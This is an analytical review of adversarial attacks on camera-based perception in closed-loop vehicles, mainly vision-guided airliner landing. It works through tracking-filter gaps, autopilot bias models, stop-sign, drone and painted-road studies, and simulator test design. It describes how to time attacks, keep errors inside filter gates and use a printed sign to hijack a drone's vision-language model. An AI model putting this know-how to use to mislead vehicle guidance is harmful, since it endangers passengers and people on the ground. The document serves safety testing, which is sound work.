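Consider an approach with 600 images in 60 seconds and a filter that drops the track after 20 misses in a row, or two seconds. An attack hides the runway in 70% of the images. If each image has an independent 70% chance of a miss, the chance that a particular series of 20 images contains only misses is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. A long gap can begin with the first image or just after any image in which the network found the runway, so the expected number of gaps of at least 20 images is

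$$0.7^{20} \times (1 + 580 \times 0.3) \approx 0.14$$

The chance of at least one such gap is about 13%. If the same number of misses, 420, come in a row, the detection rate is still 30%, but the filter has no measurements for 42 seconds. An airliner flying at 70 metres per second covers almost three kilometres in that time.

Even when misses are independent, the chance of losing the track rises steeply with the miss rate. It is below 1% when the attack hides the runway in 60% of images and about 76% when the attack hides the runway in 80%.

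*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found a similar threshold for software that tracks several objects through recorded driving video. Attacks aimed only at the detector had to succeed more than 98% of the time to affect the tracking, a rate no existing method achieved. An attack aimed at the tracker itself succeeded almost every time after changing an average of three frames. A tracking filter is good at bridging random misses, but it also carries a false measurement into later frames.

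### The stop-sign study

Jia and colleagues worked only with recorded video. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran closed-loop tests in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, which they describe as the first study to measure whether published attacks on stop-sign detection make a car run the sign. They tested five combinations of attack and detector, each with a printed pattern on the sign that is meant to make the detector miss it.

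The team printed full-size signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 to 4 metres away. They divided this range into nine distance bands and measured the detection rate in each from at least 400 video frames. A driving simulator then supplied the sign's true position, and the team randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of the real frames in a band, each simulated detection in that band had a 60% chance of being deleted.

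The rest of the simulated car was a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers. It drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per speed from different starting positions. Crossing the stop line counted as a violation.

The attack success rate, averaged over all distances, was 71.2% against the detector YOLOv2, 53.1% and 53.3% for two attacks against YOLOv3, 41.0% against YOLOv5 and 5.2% against Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues reported no violations at any of the three speeds.

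The tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, the last point from which it could stop in time, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. One of the attacks on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 62% of frames between 20 and 25 metres away, but in fewer than 10% between 15 and 20 metres, so the car still had enough detections to brake. Misses inside the minimum braking distance also count towards the success rate, but they happen too late to affect whether the car can stop.

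Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks around the whole system and called the method SysAdv. They concentrated the new attacks on the stretch of road between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the minimum braking distance. They also accounted for how many frames a moving car's camera records at each apparent size of the sign.

| Detector | Attack success rate, original | Attack success rate, redesigned | Violations at 25 / 30 / 35 mph, redesigned |
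|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% / – / – |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% / 100% / – |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

Across these six combinations of detector and speed, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. For YOLOv5 at 25 mph, the rate rose from zero to 10% only after a further change to the pattern.

At 25 mph, the overall success rate was a poor predictor of violations. The redesigned attack on YOLOv3 had a rate of 70.4% and caused violations in four of ten runs, while the original attack on YOLOv2 had a slightly higher rate, 71.2%, and caused none. Within the critical stretch, however, the redesigned attack hid the sign in 65.6% of frames and the original in only 33.1%. The detectors also differ, so the timing of the missed detections may not explain the whole difference in violations.

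### How strong the evidence is

The overall success rates include misses that the attacks did not cause. Even without an attack, YOLOv2 never found the sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate over the nine bands was 66%, and the attack raised this by only five percentage points, to 71.2%. For YOLOv5, the miss rate rose from 26% to 41%. Some of the zeros may therefore have occurred because the attacks barely changed what the detector found, rather than because of the tracker.

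The first set of results gives a violation rate of zero for every unattacked car. The later results leave out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, because they count a combination only if the unattacked car never ran the sign. The original finding may therefore rest on fewer valid combinations than it seems to. There were also few runs, and zero violations in ten would be unsurprising even if the true rate were one in five.

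Drawing the misses at random within each band mostly helps the tracker. Successive video frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame will often miss it in the next. A miss rate of 10% in a band could mean that every approach loses a few scattered frames, which a tracker bridges easily. It could also mean that one approach in ten loses the sign for the whole band, perhaps because of the light. The simulation would almost never produce that second result. Random misses can also make it harder to start a track, because Apollo's tracker needs four detections in a row to do so, and this is less likely when the detections are scattered than when the same number come in a block.

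The result also depends on how long the tracker keeps a track without new detections and on how hard the vehicle brakes. In a further test with YOLOv5 at 35 mph, violations occurred under the original attack in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings, which drop a track after six missed frames, and in 50% with those of another driving system, Autoware, which drop it after five. Both tests used gentle braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, and there were no violations with harder braking at 6 metres per second squared. The attack may not have caused all of the violations, because stopping from 35 mph at the gentler rate takes about 36 metres, and at that distance the detector found the sign in only a quarter of frames even without an attack.

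A tracker also does not stop every attack designed on single images. When Wang and colleagues replaced the stop sign with a pedestrian wearing a patterned T-shirt, an existing attack led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and their redesigned version raised this to 82%.

### Later closed-loop tests

Few studies so far follow an attack through to a failure of the whole vehicle. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level attacks, which make a network give a wrong answer, from system-level attacks, which change the surroundings so that the vehicle breaks a safety or functional requirement. Its database search returned 9,748 papers, of which 21 remained after screening. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the rarity, because the first cut, to 1,125 papers, was by publication venue.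 The paper cites Wang and colleagues as evidence that a successful model-level attack does not always lead to a system failure.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) directly varied the timing of an attack. They disturbed the camera images of two simulated cars in every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames a second. Each car used a trained network to combine the images with data from other sensors, including lidar (laser range-finding), which the researchers left undisturbed. They scored each car on the percentage of the route it completed, reduced for each infraction. A collision with another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6.

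One of the cars, Transfuser, scored 100 with clean images. With blur in every eleventh frame, it scored 36, equivalent to completing the route with two collisions. It scored 18 with blur in every fourth frame and almost zero with blur in every frame. Blurring 9% of the images was enough to cause collisions, even though the other sensors worked normally. A second sensor limits an attack only if the system gives that sensor enough weight when it conflicts with the camera.

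The other results are less regular. Severe electromagnetic interference puts coloured stripes across the image. Transfuser hardly moved when the interference affected every frame, but scored a perfect 100 with interference on every fourth frame and 21.6 with interference on every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the disturbance covers something important in the scene. Chance could also explain the results, because they used a single 1,130-metre route, reported no repeat runs and acknowledged some randomness in the simulator. The second car, Interfuser, drove so cautiously on the clean run that it ran out of time and scored 74, but it scored 100 on several attacked runs.

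An attack on a drone seems to have worked better in a closed loop than on stored images. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested a drone that uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. The attack places a sign on the dangerous roof, with readable text that labels the roof safe for landing. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reported that the success rate rose from 68.1% in the static test to 92% in a closed loop.

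The two figures are not comparable. The main static result in the current version of the paper is 72.75%, though one passage still has 68.1%. The static images came from the simulator CARLA and showed a roof crowded with people, whereas the closed-loop test used a different simulator, AirSim, and a roof covered in debris. Burbano and colleagues do not say how many runs the 92% is based on. They also replayed the same flight path with and without the sign, so the model's answers probably did not affect the images until it chose a roof. The experiment shows that the attack can determine where a simulated drone lands, but it does not measure the effect of closing the loop.

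Another of their results is more useful for landing tests. Signs designed for a single image worked on 84% of the images they were designed for but on only 48% of new ones. A sign designed for many images at once worked on 71% of new ones. A high success rate on known images may therefore not hold throughout an approach.

### From a stop sign to a runway

The main lesson of the stop-sign study should also apply to aircraft: misses matter when they last longer than the filter can coast, or when they come too late for the vehicle to recover. However, a car at 30 mph covers the last 45 metres to a stop sign in about 3.4 seconds, while an airliner at 70 metres per second takes about 86 seconds to cover the last 6,000 metres to the threshold. The aircraft's filter therefore has much longer to establish a track, often before a pattern on the ground is large enough in the image to have any effect,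 but the longer approach also leaves room for much longer gaps in detection.

Independent misses are even less realistic for a runway than for a stop sign. At 3,000 metres and ten images a second, the 30-pixel-wide runway of the earlier example grows by only 0.07 pixels from one image to the next. The network therefore receives nearly the same input each time, so its misses are likely to occur in consecutive images. A simulation that deletes runway detections at random would probably underestimate the risk of losing the track. It would be better to run the detector on each new image, or at least to reproduce the gap lengths found in real sequences.

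Failing to detect a runway also has different consequences from failing to detect a stop sign. Most stretches of road have no stop sign, so a car that fails to detect one drives on. A landing system has the runway's surveyed position stored in advance, so a long gap in detections is a clear sign that something is wrong, and the aircraft can climb away if there is still time. Missed detections alone are therefore more likely to prevent a landing than to cause a bad one, unless they begin just before touchdown. A false position that stays inside the gate causes no gap in detections, and the filter passes it on to the autopilot.

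## How false position estimates change the flight path

An autopilot can steer only by the estimated deviation from the centreline. If the estimate is 10 metres too far to the right, an aircraft on the centreline seems to be 10 metres right of it, and the autopilot banks left. It stops correcting when the estimated deviation reaches zero, which leaves the aircraft 10 metres left of the centreline. Given enough time before touchdown, a steady bias displaces the aircraft by the same distance in the opposite direction.

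Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues, in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, tested vision-based landings of a simulated Boeing 747 at Toulouse. The bank command depends on the estimated deviation and how fast it is changing. At noon in sunny weather, the lateral estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.1 metres. In darker images the error reached nearly 2 metres, mainly far from the runway. The 747 then took longer to reach the centreline and could touch down slightly to one side, typically by less than 3 metres. The tests varied the light and weather but included no attacks. Whenever the software lost the runway, the simulator supplied the true deviations instead, so the landings do not show the effect of a long gap in detections.

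### How fast a bias moves the aircraft

A first-order model is enough to show how the timing of an error affects the landing. Let $y$ be the aircraft's true distance to the right of the centreline and $b$ the error in the estimate. The autopilot moves the aircraft sideways at a speed proportional to the estimated deviation:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\frac{y + b}{\tau}$$

The time constant $\tau$ is the time the aircraft needs to complete about 63% of a correction. The examples here use 8 seconds. If the aircraft is on the centreline when a constant bias begins, its position after $t$ seconds is

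$$y(t) = -b\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

For an error that swings evenly from side to side as a sine wave with amplitude $A$ and period $T$, the aircraft settles into a swing with amplitude

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{1 + (2\pi\tau/T)^2}}$$

| Error in the estimated position | Displacement of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Steady 10 m, starting 60 s before touchdown | 10 m |
| Steady 10 m, starting 8 s before touchdown | 6.3 m |
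| Steady 10 m, starting 2 s before touchdown | 2.2 m |
| 10 m to each side, 20-second period | up to 3.7 m |
| 10 m to each side, two-second period | up to 0.4 m |

The maximum error in the estimate is 10 metres in every row, but a sine wave reaches its maximum only briefly, so its average error is smaller than that of a steady bias. An estimate that jumps between 10 metres left and 10 metres right every second allows an exact comparison. Its error is 10 metres in every image, the same as the steady bias, but the aircraft settles into a swing of only 0.6 metres. A frame metric that ignores the direction of the error gives both attacks the same score.

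After 60 seconds of steady bias, the estimated deviation is less than a centimetre, so a pilot watching a display based on the estimate would see a nearly perfect approach. A bias that starts late displaces the aircraft less but leaves it drifting sideways as it lands. If it starts two seconds before touchdown, the aircraft drifts at about one metre per second. If the same estimate steers the roll-out, the aircraft keeps moving towards the 10-metre offset on the ground.

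An error that grows slowly enough to pass the tracking filter's gate has less effect at first. If it takes ten seconds to reach 10 metres, as in the earlier example, an aircraft that touches down at that moment is 4.3 metres off the centreline in this model. An aircraft that touches down 50 seconds later is about 10 metres off.

### Why a better controller does not remove the bias

The problem extends beyond this model. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, show that a measurement error affects the output of a standard feedback loop through the same function as a command, but with the opposite sign. A controller has to follow slow commands accurately to keep an aircraft on the centreline, so it also follows slow errors accurately. It can suppress rapid errors because it does not need to respond to rapid commands.

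A slower controller reduces the effect of late errors but makes the aircraft more vulnerable to wind. With a time constant of 16 seconds instead of 8, a 10-metre bias that starts eight seconds before touchdown displaces the aircraft by 3.9 metres instead of 6.3. But a steady sideways drift of one metre per second pushes the aircraft 16 metres off the centreline instead of 8.

Designers often correct for wind with integral action, which adds up the deviation over time and increases the correction until the deviation disappears. MIT's *Introducing Integral-Based Control* (2025) uses a lecture example of a vehicle following a path to show how this removes the offset caused by a constant drift. Integral action does not remove the offset caused by a biased sensor, because the controller can only add up the estimated deviation. Austria-Forum's *Control Theory Tutorial* shows the same weakness in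 a PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. The controller rejects fast sensor noise, but slow sensor bias causes a real mismatch. To reduce the bias itself, the system needs independent information about its position.

### Rapid errors can still spoil an approach

Regulators of radio landing aids have long separated slow guidance errors from fast ones. For the microwave landing system, which uses scanning beams, eCFR's *§ 171.303 Definitions* distinguishes "path following error", which can displace the aircraft, from "control motion noise", which moves its controls and changes its attitude. Engineers isolate path following error with a filter that, for lateral guidance, mostly passes changes slower than 0.5 radians per second, or one cycle in about 13 seconds. A swing that repeats every two seconds is about six times faster, so the filter would reduce a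 10-metre swing to roughly 0.25 metres, close to the 0.4 metres in the first-order model.

The aircraft may still bank and pitch too much while trying to follow such an error. The US aviation regulator received several reports of autopilots pitching and rolling excessively as they followed fluctuations in the instrument landing system's beams, according to AIN's *FAA Reminds Pilots of Possible ILS Interference* (2012). Vehicles and other aircraft near the transmitters can cause these fluctuations.

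ICAO's *Annex 10*, the international standard for such equipment, gives limits for both effects in its 1996 guidance. Bends in the beam should displace an aircraft sideways by less than 10 metres at a height of 30 metres on the least demanding category of approach, and by less than 5 metres near the runway on the categories used in poorer visibility. On those poorer-visibility approaches, the bends should also cause less than two degrees of roll and pitch. These limits are meant to hold 95% of the time. A steady 10-metre camera bias would equal the first sideways limit and be twice the second.

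### What the first-order model leaves out

The model does not limit the bank angle. To swing 0.4 metres to each side every two seconds, an aircraft would have to bank about 22 degrees one way and then 22 degrees the other way a second later. An airliner cannot roll that fast, so it would probably move even less than the model predicts. A guidance law like that of Kraïem and colleagues could still command large bank angles unless the tracking filter smoothed the false deviation first, because the law responds to the deviation's rate of change, which reaches 31 metres per second.

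The model also overstates the effect of a very late bias. In the model, the aircraft reaches its full sideways speed at once, whereas a real aircraft has to bank and then accelerate. If the autopilot limits bank to five degrees near the ground, a real aircraft can move at most 1.7 metres sideways in two seconds, even if it reaches that bank instantly, compared with 2.2 metres in the model.

Delays in image processing and filtering further reduce the displacement caused by a late error, but they can also make the aircraft overshoot. An aircraft that touches down during an overshoot could be more than 10 metres off the centreline. Wind can add to the displacement or partly cancel it, especially if the controller has no integral action. The flare changes the time left before touchdown, and many autopilots use a different guidance law during it.

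A constant $\tau$ is another simplification. Kraïem and colleagues convert the estimated deviations into angles because existing autopilots take angles as input. If the angle's reference point is 3,000 metres beyond the threshold, a 10-metre deviation is three times as large in degrees at the threshold as it is 6,000 metres before it. Unless the autopilot compensates, its response to the same deviation becomes stronger as the aircraft approaches. The result for a 60-second bias is less sensitive to these simplifications, since a stable controller has time to remove nearly all of the estimated deviation.

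### Errors fixed in the image and errors fixed to the ground

If an error in the image stays the same size in pixels, the position error it causes shrinks as the aircraft approaches. The earlier 7-pixel shift, for example, corresponds to about 10 metres at a range of 3,000 metres and less at closer range. A camera that points slightly to one side has the same effect.

At 70 metres per second, the flight from 3,000 metres out to the threshold takes about 43 seconds. If the 7-pixel error starts 3,000 metres from the threshold, the model aircraft is about 6.5 metres off the centreline after 15 seconds. It then moves back as the error in metres shrinks, and crosses the threshold 1.8 metres off. Most of that remaining offset occurs because the aircraft corrects more slowly than the error shrinks.

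A 10-metre error fixed to the ground, such as one caused by a painted line that the network detects as the runway's edge, does not shrink during the approach, so the simulated aircraft is still 10 metres off at the threshold. In pixels, this error grows tenfold as the distance falls from 3,000 to 300 metres, so an attacker needs an increasingly large effect on the image to maintain it. A change to the scene can achieve this without adjustment, provided it still misleads the network at each distance.

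The difference is greater for range, because the range error from a given number of pixels shrinks with the square of the distance as the aircraft approaches. An error that stays constant in pixels is therefore almost harmless by the time the aircraft reaches the threshold. To affect the landing point, an attack on range has to keep the error at a similar size in metres until the last seconds.

### False height and range

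A false height estimate has the same effect vertically. If the estimate is 5 metres too high, the autopilot descends until the aircraft is 5 metres below the glide path. On a three-degree path, the aircraft would cross the threshold at about 11 metres instead of 16 and, without a flare, reach the runway about 95 metres early.

The vertical response is usually faster. The filter in eCFR's definition of path following error passes vertical errors at frequencies up to 1.5 radians per second, three times the lateral limit. If the vertical time constant is also a third as long, about 2.7 seconds, a 5-metre height error that starts two seconds before the flare moves the aircraft 2.6 metres by the time the flare begins. It also raises the descent rate at first, from a normal 3.7 metres per second to about 5.5.

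The flare is particularly sensitive to height errors. In the 747 simulation it normally starts 50 feet, or about 15 metres, above the threshold. If the estimated height were 5 metres too high, the flare would start at a true height of 10 metres. At the normal descent rate, that leaves 2.7 seconds to the ground instead of 4.1, and the landing could be hard. An estimate 5 metres too low starts the flare early, and the aircraft may float and land far down the runway.

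The effect of a range error depends on where the height estimate comes from. In the earlier example, an oversized box made the estimated range 2,000 metres instead of 3,000. If the system calculates height from that range, the height estimate is also a third too low, so the viewing angle stays correct. The aircraft remains on the path to its aiming point, but if the error lasted until the flare, a flare at an estimated 15 metres would begin at a true height of 22.5 metres.

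Now suppose that a radio altimeter supplies the correct height. A three-degree path is 157 metres above the aiming point at a range of 3,000 metres and 105 metres above it at 2,000. If the aircraft is on the path at 3,000 metres but its estimated range is 2,000, it seems to be 52 metres too high, and the autopilot descends more steeply. Combining the correct height with the false range therefore makes the flight path worse than using the false range alone. The system might detect the problem because the two measurements disagree, but only if it compares them before combining them.

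In May 2022, a false height reading led an Airbus A320 to fly too low on its approach to Paris-Charles de Gaulle. The aircraft was in a rain shower and using air pressure for vertical guidance. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 9H-EMU operated by Airhub Airlines* (2024) describes how the controller gave the crew a pressure setting of 1011 hectopascals instead of 1001. This made the altimeters read too high. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A320-233 9H-EMU, Monday 23 May 2022*, the aircraft came within 6 feet of the ground 0.8 nautical miles before the threshold.

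Near sea level, 10 hectopascals correspond to about 83 metres of height. A typical three-degree path is about 94 metres high at that distance, so the wrong setting alone would leave an aircraft about 11 metres above the ground. The recorded minimum was about 2 metres, and the difference could come from the terrain or from height lost as the crew began to climb away. The crew flew the second approach with the same wrong setting, but saw the runway lights and corrected the path themselves.

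A false height can also cause an accident without first moving the aircraft off its path. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter showed a height of −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glide slope. The aircraft lost speed and crashed short of the runway, killing nine people.

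Dekker (2023) describes a conflict in which the autothrottle was setting thrust for landing while the autopilot was still flying the approach. The cockpit gave no direct warning of the altimeter fault. A simulation that recorded only deviation from the glide path would have missed the early part of this failure, so tests of false heights also need to record engine power and airspeed.

### How displacement changes the next images

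All the calculations so far set the error in advance, but in a closed loop the error can change with the view. The view starts to change before the aircraft has moved far. In the first-order model, a 10-metre bias initially makes the aircraft move sideways at 1.25 metres per second. An airliner flying at 70 metres per second has to turn by about one degree to do this, which moves the whole scene about 35 pixels across the image. That is five times the 7-pixel shift that produced the false position at 3,000 metres. The aircraft also banks during the correction, which rotates the image. Images taken along the centreline with the wings level include none of these views.

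An attack may become stronger from the new position. If the error is 10 metres on the centreline and grows by half a metre for each metre of displacement, the final displacement $d$ has to satisfy

$$d = 10 + 0.5\,d$$

which gives 20 metres. If the error instead shrinks by half a metre for each metre of displacement, the aircraft settles at 6.7 metres. A test on the centreline would give an error of 10 metres in both cases. If the error grows by a metre or more for each metre of displacement, there is no point of balance, and the aircraft keeps moving away until the attack weakens, the view changes or the approach ends.

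An attack can also stop working abruptly as the aircraft moves away from the centreline. For example, a pattern might cause a 10-metre error within 4 metres of the centreline and none farther out. The aircraft moves away until it is about 4 metres off, where the error disappears and it starts to return. The error then reappears, and the aircraft moves out again. It stays near 4 metres, and because the average error has to match that displacement, the pattern affects about 40% of the images, compared with 100% of images taken from the centreline.

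A pattern near the threshold leaves the picture when the aircraft flies over it, but the aircraft does not return to the centreline at once. In the model, an aircraft that is 10 metres off the centreline at that point is still 5.4 metres off if it touches down five seconds later, even if its position estimate becomes correct immediately.

The tracking filter can delay the recovery. In the earlier example, its gate extended 6.7 metres to either side of the predicted position. If a slowly growing error has moved that prediction 10 metres from the true position, the filter rejects correct measurements after the attack ends until its uncertainty has grown enough to widen the gate to include them.

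Kraïem and colleagues' software has another feedback path. It searches for the runway in only part of each image and follows that area from one image to the next. Occasionally it compares the area with the one expected from the aircraft's estimated state, and resets the search if the two differ greatly. This normally keeps the search from drifting, but under attack a false estimate could move the search to the wrong part of the image, and the next measurement would come from there. The published landings do not test this possibility.

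### The Phantom Path study

Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, tested their Phantom Path attack both on a camera alone and on a simulated drone that steered by the false position estimates. The attack shows a moving pattern on a screen to mislead ORB-SLAM3, software that uses camera images to build a map and track the camera's position within it. Without data from another sensor, ORB-SLAM3 can register the pattern's movement as movement of the camera.

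In the camera-only tests, a stationary camera faced the screen for 30 seconds from 0.8 to 1.3 metres away. Because the camera did not move, any change in its estimated position was an error. The largest error was 252 metres, recorded by a real camera at night from 0.8 metres away. In the simulated version of the test, the largest was about 125 metres. Ebine and colleagues attribute the higher real-world errors to the screen filling more of the real camera's view.

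In the full simulation, a drone started on the floor of a virtual warehouse, 60 metres from a screen 12 metres wide and 9 metres high. It was supposed to take off and fly forward at a height of 3 metres. The attack pushed its estimated position upwards, so the controller steered it down to compensate. Its true path ended about 70 metres below its starting point, though the paper's conclusion gives about 60 metres. Smaller screens caused smaller deviations, and the software lost track of the drone's position once it had passed the screen.

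The 252 metres are an error in the estimated position of a stationary camera, while the 70 metres are a change in the actual position of a simulated drone. The tests also used different distances and screens, so the smaller figure does not show that the control loop reduced the error. To measure the loop's effect, the researchers would have to apply the same attack to a drone on a fixed path and compare its position estimates with those from the freely steered drone.

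The 70-metre fall is also unrealistic. The drone started on the floor, so the simulation apparently let it pass through the ground. A real drone would have crashed within a few metres. The simulation also used simplified flight dynamics and a basic path-following controller, and the drone had no inertial sensors to check the camera-based position estimates against.

ORB-SLAM3 tracks its position relative to a map it builds itself, so a false movement can keep adding to the error. An aircraft that measures its position from surveyed runway corners should not build up errors in quite the same way, because each image gives it a new position relative to fixed points. The size of the result therefore does not transfer to a runway approach, but the direction of the response does. When the estimated position moved up, the controller flew the drone down.

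## Running an attacked approach in a simulator

The flight-path calculations so far used a position error set in advance and a one-line model of the aircraft. A simulator can instead take the error from the real perception software and use a full flight model. The usefulness of the result depends on where the attack enters the loop and how closely the simulated approach resembles a real one.

### The loop, step by step

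A complete test goes like this:

1. Choose the aircraft and its starting position, the wind, the light and the runway. Fix the random seed, the number from which the simulator generates gusts, sensor noise and everything else that varies by chance.
2. Render the image that the camera would take from the aircraft's current position and attitude.
3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Run the perception software, tracking filter and controller as they would run on board.
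5. Advance the flight dynamics to the moment of the next image. If the flight model updates 100 times a second and the camera takes ten images a second, this means ten updates.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the aircraft touches down, goes around or hits something.
7. Record the outcome, such as the touchdown point and the sideways speed, beside the frame metrics and the signed position error for every image.
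8. Fly the approach again from the same seed without the attack.

Step 3 comes at this point in the sequence only for attacks on the image. A painted pattern has to be in the scene before the simulator renders it, and an error added directly to the position estimate comes after perception.

The tester needs the unattacked flight in step 8 because wind also moves the touchdown point. With the same seed, both aircraft meet the same gusts, so most of the difference between their touchdown points comes from the attack. If touchdown points have a standard deviation of 3 metres and the paired landings have a correlation of 0.9, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 1.3 metres. For uncorrelated landings it would be 4.2 metres, and the tester would need about ten times as many approaches for the same precision.

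If the gusts and the camera noise draw on one stream of random numbers, a single extra draw during the attacked flight changes every later gust and breaks the pairing. Giving each source of randomness its own stream avoids this.

A third flight provides the comparison missing from the Phantom Path study. In this flight, the attack is still present, but the aircraft is held to the path of the unattacked flight.

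### Three places to insert the attack

The method that needs the least computation leaves out the camera. The tester takes the true position from the simulator, adds an error and passes the result to the filter. With no images to render, the tester can run thousands of approaches quickly to find how large a bias the controller tolerates, or how late the bias can start. But the test cannot show whether any image would produce that error. It also omits the feedback from the aircraft's displacement to the error, unless the tester has measured how the error changes with the view and included that in the model.

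Changing the rendered image puts the real network back in the loop. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) did this for an aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane simulator under the control of a neural network. An automated search for the most likely image disturbances that would cause a failure found some that made the network steer the aircraft off the runway. The network was more vulnerable when the camera was pointed at a gap between the dashes of the centreline. Tests on stored images could reveal the same weakness, but only a test with a moving aircraft shows whether it reaches the next dash in time to correct the error.

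An image-level attack corresponds to an intruder who can alter the data between the camera and the computer. It can change every pixel in every frame, and the changes need not resemble anything on the ground, so it may overstate what an attacker could do with paint. Paint is severely limited because the camera sees the runway at an angle of only three degrees. With the earlier focal length of 2,000 pixels, one pixel at a range of 3,000 metres covers 1.5 metres across the runway but about 29 metres along it. A painted square 10 metres on a side would be about 7 pixels wide and a third of a pixel tall at that range, and 67 pixels wide and 3.5 pixels tall at 300 metres.

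When the tester places an object in the simulated scene, the renderer computes this foreshortening, along with the shadows and the changing angle. The object stays the same throughout the approach, and the aircraft's position determines how it affects the image. Of the three methods, this is the closest to a real painted or printed attack, but it also depends most on the quality of the graphics.

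### Painted lines on a simulated road

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues used this third method on a car. They placed black lines on the road in CARLA, a driving simulator, and had two networks drive over them. Each network turned camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, with no position estimate in between. The simulation ran at ten images a second, and a typical run lasted 60 to 100 images. They measured how much of the car was in the wrong lane or off the road, and how hard it collided.

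The team then used an automated search to find harmful patterns for one of the networks. With the most effective version of the search, 95% of the 600 patterns tried on a right turn led to a collision. On a straight road, 7.5% did, although the car entered the opposite lane in 77% of runs. The search concentrates on patterns that work, so these percentages are not the odds that an arbitrary line on the road would cause a crash. A runway approach resembles the straight road more than the turn, but an aircraft has no kerb or lane to follow and uses different networks, so the lower collision rate on the straight road offers little reassurance about landing.

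The study's most useful finding is that adding up the steering angles over a run is an unreliable measure of an attack's strength. The sum seemed an obvious measure because a car that leaves its lane must have steered. It separated successful attacks from failed ones on the right turn, but on the straight road and the left turn it was nearly the same for a successful attack, a failed attack and no attack.

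On the straight road, the reason was that the car steered back after leaving its path, so the two movements cancelled in the sum. The network had learned to do this from examples in which the car started out of position. On the left turn, the successful attack also changed the throttle, and the car sped up. When Boloor and colleagues instead added up the absolute differences from the unattacked run, their search found many more harmful patterns.

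The same cancellation would occur on an approach. An aircraft that shifts 10 metres left banks left to start moving and right to stop, so its bank angles add up to roughly zero even though it lands 10 metres off the centreline. Testers therefore need to record where the aircraft went as well as what the controller commanded.

Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a different turn at a junction without any collision or lane violation. They made it drive straight on instead of turning right in 26% of attempts, but never made it turn left instead of driving straight on. The aviation equivalent would be a smooth landing on the wrong strip, which a test that scored only smoothness would count as a successful landing.

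### The Michigan landing study

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (January 2021) describes a camera-guided landing system that Sara Shoouri and colleagues at the University of Michigan built and tested with the perception software in the loop. The aircraft was a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aeroplane, approaching runway 06 at Ann Arbor. X-Plane supplied the images and flight physics, and the landing software ran in Simulink, a program for modelling control systems.

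The neural network YOLO first found the rough position of the runway. The Michigan team trained it on 450 X-Plane images that they had labelled by hand. The team had also marked the runway corners on reference images taken along the ideal approach path, and the software compared the runway in the current image with these. It used the matching features to work out how the view of the flat runway differed between the images, and from that it located the corners in the current image. A filter smoothed the corner positions, and two versions of the perspective-n-point method computed the pose, one for position and the other for orientation.

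Height from vision was the least reliable estimate, so Shoouri and colleagues also tried the system with height from a barometer, after filtering out some of the instrument's delay. The mean height error fell from 0.69 metres to 0.03 metres. That smaller error corresponds to about 0.004 hectopascals of air pressure, but American controllers give altimeter settings in steps worth about 3 metres of height, so a real barometric height would be far less accurate.

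Two proportional-integral controllers steered the aircraft, one sideways and one vertically. The vertical controller calculated the height it wanted from the estimated distance $x$ to the threshold:

$$h_c = h_{\text{threshold}} + x \tan 3^\circ$$

In this arrangement, a correct height combined with a false range can do more harm than a false range alone. If the estimated range is 15% too long at 800 metres, the desired height is 6.3 metres too high, and the barometer reading does not reveal the error.

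#### What counted as a good approach

The team wrote down five requirements for the final approach, based on guidance from the US aviation regulator and on pilots' experience:

- The forward speed stays between 5 knots below and 10 knots above 1.3 times the stalling speed.
- The sideways speed stays below 3 knots, or 1.5 metres per second.
- The aircraft never climbs, and never descends more than twice as fast as a three-degree path requires.
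- It stays within two degrees of the centreline, measured from a point 3,048 metres beyond the threshold.
- It stays within a band around the three-degree path, roughly 0.7 degrees either way plus an allowance of 305 metres along the runway.

In the notation of temporal logic, which describes how conditions must hold over time, the full requirement is

$$(\Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2 \wedge \Phi_3 \wedge \Phi_4 \wedge \Phi_5)\;\mathcal{U}\;(h \le 15\ \text{ft})$$

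All five conditions must hold until ($\mathcal{U}$) the height falls to 15 feet, where the flare begins. Two real flights, by a regional jet and a Cessna 172, met nearly all of these conditions but broke the one on forward speed. Shoouri and colleagues suggest that noisy measurements may be the reason, and note that their limits are rough and that pilots need not follow them exactly.

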